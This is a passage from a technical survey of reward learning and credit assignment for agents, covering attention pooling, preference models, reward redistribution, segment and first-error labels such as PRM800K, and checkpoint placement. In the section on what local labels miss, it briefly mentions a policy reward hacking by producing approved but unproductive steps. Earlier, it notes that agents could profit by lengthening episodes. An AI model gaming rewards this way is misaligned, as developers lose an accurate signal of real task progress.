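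| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL had the highest AUC on bags but was barely better than guessing on individual digits. Conjunctive pooling did far better on digits than the other three methods, though its AUC slightly overstates its performance, since its F1 score fell from 0.79 on bags to 0.64 on digits.

These results are more convincing than the theorem. Jang and Kwon define the error on an instance as the error in predicting the bag's label from that instance. Under this definition, the theorem's central equality can fail for conjunctive pooling. Suppose an episode has two steps, each independently worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its label is their average. A conjunctive model with equal weights and the true rewards predicts every label exactly, so the lowest error on bags is 0. But the best prediction of the label from one step alone has a mean squared error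 of 1/16, so the right-hand side of the equality is 1/16.

Measuring the error against each step's own reward would restore the equality in this example by making both sides 0. But the equality would then mean only that a perfect solution exists, and training could still find another that fits the bags equally well with the wrong rewards. *LadderMIL* (2025) restates one of Jang and Kwon's conditions to support its own method, but calls it necessary, so meeting it doesn't guarantee correct instance labels.

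Jang and Kwon's advice about order is harder to apply to episodes. They argue that a model can't learn instance labels if it extracts features with a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, because each instance's features then include information from earlier ones. They recommend using such information only to set the attention weights. On synthetic time series, they scored how well each model ranked the relevant time points, where 1 is perfect. A model without a recurrent network scored 0.676. Adding one raised the score to 0.714 when it affected only the attention weights and lowered it to 0.523 when it affected only the predictions.

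A step's reward may depend on what came before, as in the task with the key, and a model that follows this advice can't represent that. Treating each prefix as an instance avoids this conflict because the instance then includes the earlier steps. But Jia and colleagues point out that attention could then focus entirely on the last prefix, as their maximum-pooling model did. When they trained models on PRM800K and tested them on ProcessBench, both attention pooling and conjunctive pooling located errors less well than the softmax-weighted sum.

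### Learning rewards from preferences

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses attention to model how people compare two segments of behaviour. It gives each step a reward $\hat r_t$, which can depend on everything up to that step, and a weight $w_t$, which can depend on the whole segment. The weights sum to 1. The probability of preferring one segment is the usual logistic function of its weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$, minus the other segment's.

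The motivation is that people react strongly to remarkable moments, as in the peak-end experiments. The researchers themselves compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of segments per data set, which took at most 10 minutes for most data sets and one to two hours for the others. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and compared these agents with ones trained on other reward models. Scores for mazes and locomotion are normalised against an expert, and scores for the robot arm are success rates.

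| Tasks | True reward | Network that sees only the current step | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

This is strong evidence that the model produces useful rewards, but the comparison measures policies rather than step rewards. It also changes the network and the weighting together, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Kim and colleagues plotted the weights for a successful and a failed segment in a maze. The weights rose sharply when the agent turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. Both are plausible critical moments, but the reader needs the learned rewards to tell that the first is good and the second bad.

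The agent learns from $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights, so it may maximise something other than the weighted sum that the preference model uses. Suppose one segment has rewards of (4, 0) with weights of (0.9, 0.1), and another has rewards of (3, 3). The model predicts that people prefer the first segment, because its weighted sum is 3.6 and the second's is 3. An agent trained to maximise the unweighted sum would choose the second, which totals 6 rather than 4.

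A constant added to every reward is also harder to detect from preferences here. Under the sum rule, comparing segments of different lengths reveals it. With weights that sum to 1, adding 5 to every reward raises both weighted sums by 5, whatever the lengths, so no comparison can reveal the change. But an agent then earns an extra 5 for each step it adds to an episode.

### Sharing out a reward

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply attention to the training of language models. A reward model usually gives one score to a complete response, although the language model chose its tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. The reward model is itself a transformer and computes attention weights on the way to its score. The researchers take these weights from its last layer, average them over the layer's parallel attention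 heads and use them to divide the score among the tokens. With $r_C$ for the score and $\alpha_t$ for the weight on token $t$, the token's reward is

$$\hat r_t = \beta\, \alpha_t\, r_C + (1-\beta)\, r_C \,\mathbf{1}[t = T],$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of the score to share out and the last term leaves the rest on the final token. If $\beta = 1$, the score is 10 and the weights on three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the tokens get 1, 7 and 2.

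Chan and colleagues treat this as potential-based shaping to prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Their potential is the score multiplied by the attention so far, which depends on how the response ends, so it isn't strictly a function of the text so far when the model samples its words at random. The best policy is still unchanged because the shares add up to $r_C$, so every response keeps its total reward and every policy keeps its expected return.

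That argument works for any weights that sum to 1, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that the shares reflect what each token contributed. The signs of the shares can also be arbitrary, because a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the model's predictions, but it turns a score of −2 into 3, which switches every token in that response from blame to credit.

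Chan and colleagues report results about policies, namely faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue. *RED* (2024), a later method for dividing rewards among tokens, uses their method as a baseline and evaluates both by average reward scores and win rates, which again measure the finished responses.

### Why rough shares can speed up learning

In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025) state the general result that redistributing reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it preserves the total for every bag, where a bag is a stretch of an episode or the whole episode. They note that even dividing the reward equally among the steps meets this condition. For example, giving each of 100 steps a reward of 2 leads to the same optimal policies as giving 200 at the end.

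In practice, the delay makes a large difference. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a step from the value of the next one, so information about a final reward has to pass back through 99 earlier steps. Equal shares give every step a signal immediately. The signal is wrong for most steps, but over many bags, steps that occur mostly in good bags receive more reward on average, and the agent learns to repeat them.

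We can compare these effects using experiments by Tang and colleagues. Their model, the Reward Bag Transformer, predicts a reward for each step. It is trained to make these rewards add up to the bag's total and to predict the next state. Each reward is an attention-weighted average of values from the whole sequence. If two steps have values of 2 and 0, and each attends equally to both, each gets a reward of 1.

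These are the average returns over six training runs, with bags of 25 to 200 steps:

| Task | No redistribution | Equal shares | Reward Bag Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 318 | 3,353 | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 788 | 10,854 | 11,282 |
| Walker2d | 193 | 4,145 | 4,983 |
| Ant | 1 | 369 | 5,123 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, splitting the episode's reward equally among its steps achieved about 96% of the transformer's return. A high return on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of accurate credit. But equal shares barely worked on Ant, so the transformer must have supplied something useful there, although it could have been a helpfully shaped reward rather than the true one.

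Tang and colleagues also looked at the step rewards directly, for one Hopper episode of 1,000 steps with bags of 100. In their plot, the predicted rewards closely follow the rise and fall of the true ones, and the peaks come when the agent is on the ground and ready to leap. This is the most relevant evidence from the three reward-learning studies, but it covers a single episode, and they give no error figure.

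### Is attention an explanation?

Multiple-instance researchers still cite "Attention is not Explanation", for example in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026). One reason to agree with its title is that a step with a large weight need not have a large effect on the prediction. Suppose two steps both have a reward of 1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the prediction is 1. If we delete the first step, the second step's weight becomes 1 and the prediction is still 1.

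In a transformer, it is also unclear which step a weight refers to. The embedding of step 9 can already contain information from step 3, so a large weight on step 9 may reflect what happened at step 3. Even a weight that correctly shows what the model relied on may point to evidence of failure, such as the agent's message that it could not complete the booking, instead of the cause.

Defenders can reply that these objections address too strong a claim, and that the weights may still be good enough to show a person where to look first, which is how Ilse and colleagues hoped doctors would use them. If the weights highlight the wrong step, the person loses a few minutes of reading, but the policy doesn't change as it would with a wrong reward. The developer can also delete or edit the highlighted step to see whether the prediction depends on it, though this check has the same limits as other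 such tests for spurious credit.

Attention weights can also guide training. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) takes attention weights from a separate model that predicts future states, and uses them to divide a predicted return among the steps. An extra loss term pulls the learned rewards towards these shares, while the main term still fits people's preferences. The paper doesn't use the weights themselves as rewards, because a step can matter a great deal for predicting what happens next without being worth much. For example, dropping a glass largely determines the next few seconds but shouldn't earn a high reward.

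## What do labels on segments or single steps add?

Labeling parts of an episode replaces one large bag with smaller ones. Under the sum rule, each of these labels adds an equation for the step rewards, which can help distinguish the rewards of steps that whole-episode labels leave indistinguishable.

Suppose an agent's log contains only two kinds of episode, ABC with a return of 6 and ABCC with a return of 9. Subtracting gives C = 3, and therefore A + B = 3. More episodes of either kind can't divide that 3, because A and B always occur together. Now a rater also scores a segment, meaning a run of consecutive steps, that contains only A, and gives it 1:

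$$\begin{pmatrix} 6\\9\\1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&2\\1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r_A\\r_B\\r_C \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only solution is A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3.

One segment label was enough because the boundary fell between A and B. A score of 3 for the segment AB would have added nothing, since it already follows from the returns. The developer can find a useful boundary before paying for labels. Suppose $D$ is the table of visit counts for the two episodes. The returns leave the step rewards ambiguous along the vector $v = (1, -1, 0)$, because $Dv = 0$. A label on a segment with counts $d$ helps only if $d^\top v \neq 0$. This product is 1 for A alone and 0 for AB.

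Varying the segment boundaries across episodes also helps. If a step's reward may depend on its position and every episode has 50 steps, episode labels leave 49 constants free. Cutting every episode into the same five segments still leaves 45. But adding constants to the step rewards leaves every label unchanged only if the constants sum to zero within every labelled segment, so if each position is a boundary in some episode, they must all be zero.

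Segment labels limit shaping in the same way. In the form-filling example, the step rewards (2, 2, 2) and (7, −2, 1) gave the same total, but a score of 2 for opening the form rules out (7, −2, 1).

All of this assumes that raters score an episode by adding up its step values, and a developer can test that with segment labels. Take the ticket episode with step values (2, 2, −3, 1, 2). A rater who averages the most extreme step value and the last one gives 2 to the first two steps, −0.5 to the last three and −0.5 to the whole episode. The segment scores add up to 1.5, not −0.5, so the developer can tell that this rater isn't adding.

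### What a first-error mark settles

Under the any-error rule, a rater can mark the first wrong step. Prefixes that end before the marked step are then correct, and prefixes that include it contain an error. In a failed chain of 20 steps, the first error could be at any of 20 positions, so marking it adds up to $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits to the fail label.

The fail label may provide very little information. If 95% of chains fail, learning that another one failed provides 0.07 bits. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about hard maths problems, where most solutions contain an error. First-error marks also work on problems the model never solves, where pass-or-fail labels can't distinguish a correct opening from a wrong one.

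Marks can help a policy more when the learner chooses its own episodes. In the 20-step combination lock, a mark at step $k$ reveals the right action at every step up to $k$. In a log of random episodes, only one episode in 524,288 gets the first 19 actions right and so reveals the last one. A learner that chooses its own episodes needs at most 20 marks, because it can repeat the actions it knows are right and each new mark reveals at least one more.

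Giving a separate verdict on each of four blocks of five actions works even with the random log. Each block is entirely right in one episode out of 32, so the learner has seen all four correct blocks after about 66 episodes on average. However, the rater has to judge each block by itself. If the rater instead judges all the actions so far, the last block passes only when all 20 actions are right.

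### Comparing the forms of annotation

The table compares the options for an episode of 20 steps under the any-error rule. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, so it is an upper limit on the information an answer carries.

| Annotation | Bits at most | What the rater reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | The result or the whole episode | Doesn't locate the error |
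| Preference between two segments | 1 | Both segments | Has no zero point |
| "Is everything right so far?" at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 2.3 | The whole episode | Leaves five candidate steps |
| Separate verdicts on four segments | 4 | The whole episode | Can miss errors that span segments |
| First-error mark | 4.4 | Everything up to the first error | Hides later errors |
| Verdict on every step | 20 | The whole episode | Correctness can be unclear after an error |
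| Marked spans with error types | More than 20 | The whole episode | Raters disagree about boundaries |

For proofs and calculations, first-error marks look like good value because the rater can stop reading at the error.

Preferences between segments are more useful when combined with episode scores. Suppose raters' preferences show that segment B is worth 1 more than segment A. This doesn't determine either value, but if the episode scores also show that A + B = 3, then A = 1 and B = 2.

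### When segment labels improve the policy

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study how much an exploring agent gains when each episode of $H$ steps is split into $m$ equal segments and each segment is labeled. The gain depends on the kind of label.

They first consider a rater who gives each segment a thumbs up or down. Unlike the any-error rule, the rating depends on the sum of the segment's step rewards, $x$, and is a thumbs up with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The curve is nearly flat for large $x$, so a segment worth 10 gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time and one worth 9 gets it 99.988% of the time. Hardly any label would show the difference. If the same total is split equally among ten shorter segments, each is worth 1 or 0.9, and the probabilities are 73% and 71%, which are much further apart.

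Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the analysis to rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. They prove that, in the worst case, total regret over $K$ episodes is at least about

$$e^{H r_{\max}/(2m)}\; d\,\sqrt{mK},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of a step reward. For a fixed average shortfall, the number of episodes therefore grows as $m\,e^{H r_{\max}/m}$. With 50 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.2$, this factor changes as follows:

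| Segments per episode | Relative number of episodes | Relative number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 297 | 594 |
| 5 | 37 | 185 |
| 10 | 27 | 272 |
| 50 | 61 | 3,054 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. Both papers' algorithms have upper bounds with the same exponential factor, so the steep fall at the top of the table is real. The small rise at the bottom is weaker evidence because it is based only on lower bounds.

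If the label is instead a noisy sum of the step rewards, the number of segments hardly matters. Liu and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of $d\sqrt{HK}$ for every $m$, up to logarithmic factors. In their model, each step adds its own noise, so cutting an episode into segments spreads the same noise over more labels. Some tasks still benefit from more segments, such as the two-action chain with a separate coin flip at each step.

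These results are about regret and don't contradict the ABC example. An exploring agent can try A without B if that is possible. If it isn't, the agent doesn't need to know how A and B share their reward. A developer looking for faults in a fixed log does need to know this.

Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose segment boundaries based on the features of the steps. In their upper bound for thumbs-up labels, this choice affects only logarithmic factors, and equal segments give the best bound. That doesn't prove other boundaries are worse, because it is only an upper bound. For recovering step rewards, the boundary between A and B was decisive.

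### Human step labels in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran an early comparison on grade-school arithmetic. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. Annotating 1,560 solutions this way produced 9,856 prefix labels.

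The researchers had so few of these labels that they didn't train the step-supervised reward model from scratch. They started from a reward model already trained on final answers, for which they had sampled many more solutions. The experiment therefore tested what a few step labels add to many episode labels. Each reward model helped to pick an answer from 96 candidate solutions:

| Reward model | Wrong final answers | Solutions with a reasoning mistake, among those with right answers |
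|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Then trained on first-error marks | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The improvement is small and uncertain. The last column ranges from 0.6% to 8.3% for the first model and from 0.5% to 6.5% for the second, depending on whether one or both annotators had to find a mistake.

On the training solutions, two annotators agreed about the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had screened 91 candidate annotators, accepted 21 and later removed four for low agreement, which slightly inflates these figures. On solutions with right final answers, annotators agreed 87% of the time about whether all the reasoning was correct, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions had correct reasoning, so annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

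Uesato and colleagues suggest that solutions with wrong answers usually contain a clear mistake, whereas mistakes in solutions with right answers are subtler. This is a problem for step supervision because annotators are least reliable on the solutions where an answer check misses the error and a human label would add the most.

Lightman and colleagues collected many more labels on harder problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions. Before labelling the main part of the data, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

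Labeling steps only up to the first error made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner. Both kinds of label imply that every step of a correct solution is correct, and the step labels add only the position of the first error when a solution is wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that the two also take people a similar amount of work when there is no easy way to check the answer, because deciding whether a solution is correct then means looking for its first mistake.

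In the largest experiment in "Let's Verify Step by Step", a reward model trained on the step labels in PRM800K picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 recent exam questions, with 100 candidate solutions each, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels.

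A smaller experiment did. The researchers used their best reward model in place of human labellers and trained small models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

- the position of the first error, according to the large model
- a pass or fail for the whole solution, according to the large model
- a pass or fail from checking the final answer.

Each small model then picked one of 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Training on whole-solution labels from the large model worked noticeably better than training on labels from answer checks. The gap between step labels and whole-solution labels from the same large model is good evidence that knowing where a mistake occurs helps. The gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label probably comes from flawed solutions that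 reach the right answer.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The judge was a model, so its labels may have been easier for another model to learn than human labels would be. And the outcome-trained models were trained with each solution's label copied to every token, which is a crude way to use such labels. A pooling method might have narrowed the gap.

Lightman and colleagues also tested how to choose which solutions to label. They filled 80% of the training set with wrong solutions that an early reward model had scored highly. They estimated that one label chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on random solutions. Developers who select solutions this way need a separate random sample for testing, because the selected solutions don't show how often errors normally occur. Only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer.

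### Marking spans in written answers

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers read a language model's long answers to factual questions and marked each span that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent or factually wrong. They also noted missing information, which is a property of the whole answer. The researchers trained one reward model for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, one for factual errors and one for missing information, then used all three to train the language model. For comparison, the same workers gave ordinary preferences between answers.

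Two workers each annotated 300 of the answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so much of the spans' apparent precision was noise, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore converted the spans into labels on sentences and parts of sentences.

Workers took about six minutes per question, either to mark one answer or to compare four answers in six pairs, so marking covered a quarter as many answers in the same time. Experts needed far longer, about 27 minutes per run, to look for decisive errors in failed agent runs.

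The reward model for overall preferences predicted only 57.2% of them correctly. The model for missing information was right in 70.9% of comparisons, and the model for factual errors classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. These tasks aren't equally hard, but the results are consistent with the finding that workers agreed more on specific questions than on overall quality.

People then compared 200 answers from the resulting language models. They preferred the model trained on detailed feedback in 61 cases (30.5%) and the one trained on preferences in 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied. That difference could easily be chance. The model trained on detailed feedback had a clearer lead on completeness, at 39 wins to 19, but the completeness labels applied to whole answers, so that gain can't come from locating errors within an answer. Annotators also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant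 text in its answers. The experiment changed both which parts of an answer the feedback covered and what the feedback was about, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to these improvements.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues separates the effect of reward timing from the effect of extra human labels. They trained a language model to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity scorer in two ways. One version received a single reward at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. These differences add up to the total change in toxicity, so both versions rewarded nearly the same thing overall. The highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.130 with the final reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards relied on scoring unfinished text, a kind of checkpoint that a program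 could provide here without extra human labels.

### Where to put checkpoints

If the evidence about a step fades before the outcome, a checkpoint can measure it earlier. Emadi models a checkpoint as an evaluation of the agent's state partway through the episode, such as a check of whether the work so far is valid. If a checkpoint follows step $t$ at time $u$, the evidence decays over only $u - t$ steps instead of $H - t$. Under the Signal Decay Bound, this shorter gap reduces the number of episodes needed to test the step.

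The hardest step to test is the one farthest from its next checkpoint. If every step loses the same share of the signal, the best way to place $m$ checkpoints is to space them evenly, because this makes the longest gap as short as possible:

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{H}{m+1} \right\rceil .$$

Spacing the checkpoints evenly is minimax-optimal, meaning that no other placement has a lower worst-case error. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checkpoints, even spacing had a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three other placements. The simulated process lost signal at a constant rate, as the theorem assumes.

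Emadi uses a greedy rule to place checkpoints when some steps lose more signal than others. The signal loss at step $t$ is $\ln(1/\eta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the fraction of the signal that survives the step. Starting from the beginning, the developer puts each checkpoint as late as possible while keeping the total signal loss since the previous one within a limit set by the number of episodes. This rule uses the fewest checkpoints of any schedule that stays within the limit.

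Emadi's example is a customer's 50 contacts with a company. Each of the first 11 contacts adds 0.51 to a segment's total, and each later one adds 0.05. With 1,000 customers, the limit for a segment is about 5.9. The greedy rule places only one checkpoint, after 16 contacts. A checkpoint at the midpoint would be too late, because the first 25 contacts total about 6.3.

How many checkpoints a developer should buy depends on their price. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps, a fraction $\eta = 0.9$ of the signal survives each step, and the two versions of a step initially differ by a divergence of $\Delta^2 = 0.1$. Running an episode and checking its outcome costs \$0.10. Leaving out a factor for the permitted error, Emadi's bound on the total cost is

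$$\frac{0.10 + m\,c}{\eta^{L}\,\Delta^2},$$

where $c$ is the price of a checkpoint.

| Checkpoints | Longest gap | Episodes | Total at \$2 per checkpoint | Total at \$10 per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5,565 | \$560 | \$560 |
| 1 | 30 | 236 | \$500 | \$2,400 |
| 4 | 12 | 36 | \$290 | \$1,400 |
| 9 | 6 | 19 | \$340 | \$1,700 |

If each checkpoint label costs \$2, using four checkpoints halves the total cost, but at \$10 the developer should run more episodes instead. For an agent that takes 100 steps, checkpoints are worth using even at \$10, because outcome labels alone would cost about \$38,000 and using nine checkpoints would cost about \$2,600.

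Longer episodes need more checkpoints. To keep the number of episodes polynomial in $H$, the gaps between checkpoints can grow no faster than $\log H$, so the number of checkpoints must grow at least in proportion to $H/\log H$. For example, ignoring $\Delta^2$, if $\eta = 0.9$ and the developer accepts up to $H^2$ episodes, an episode of 1,000 steps needs 7 checkpoints and one of 10,000 steps needs 57.

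Mistakes by the person at the checkpoint reduce its benefit. If they halve the signal, the effect is the same as adding about 6.6 steps at $\eta = 0.9$. As with the critical horizon, a learner that also uses the content of the episodes may need fewer checkpoints than these figures suggest.

### What local labels miss

A segment boundary can separate steps that cause a failure only in combination. For example, an agent might copy a customer file into a shared folder at step 4 and make the folder public at step 30. Either action may be fine without the other. A rater who sees the steps in separate segments may pass both, although the episode ends in a data leak. The any-error rule fails here because no segment is wrong by itself.

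Raters who see only a segment may also lack the information to judge it. In the museum example, steps 4 to 9 are a sensible search of the wrong website. They look useless only to a rater who has seen step 3. The developer has to decide whether a label should describe the quality of the decisions in a segment or the state of the work at its end, and then tell the raters.

Approving each step doesn't guarantee progress either. In an early phase of collecting PRM800K, labellers judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Lightman and colleagues report that these solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. An outcome label would expose this problem at once, but a policy trained only on step labels could learn to produce such steps, as in the reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues observed.

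Agreement between annotators can't reveal a bias that they share. If two annotators each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss a given error only 4% of the time. If their training or instructions make them miss the same errors, the figure is 20%, and they agree more often. Screening labellers by their agreement with the researchers removes careless people but favours those who make the same mistakes as the researchers. In Wu and colleagues' evaluation, the same group of workers annotated the training data and judged the final answers, so an error they shared could have raised the scores.

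### Do better algorithms make step labels unnecessary?

Labels on segments or single steps may add little. Learning from episode totals is at most polynomially harder than learning from step rewards if the data have good coverage. With clean episode labels, pooling models come close to models trained on step labels. Gadetsky and colleagues found that their unsupervised reward model was competitive with models trained on human step labels at picking the best of eight solutions.

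Only the pooling result is direct evidence about locating errors. The theorem concerns the return of a policy, and picking the best of eight solutions requires ranking finished solutions well. Even the pooling experiments relied on human step labels, one for its clean episode labels and another to choose the temperature.

No algorithm can use episode labels alone to separate two steps that always occur together. Separating them requires another source of information, such as segment labels or a language model's prior training. A language model may correctly classify an apology as harmless even if no successful episode contains one. Its classifications could replace many step labels in training, but the developer still has to check whether the model is right.

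Better algorithms therefore weaken the case for labelling every step of a large training set much more than the case for labelling a small number of steps. Those few labels can set a threshold or temperature, resolve a known ambiguity such as the one between A and B, and test the finished model. If experts mark the decisive error in 200 randomly chosen failures and the model finds half of those errors, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The marking takes 90 hours at 27 minutes per failure.
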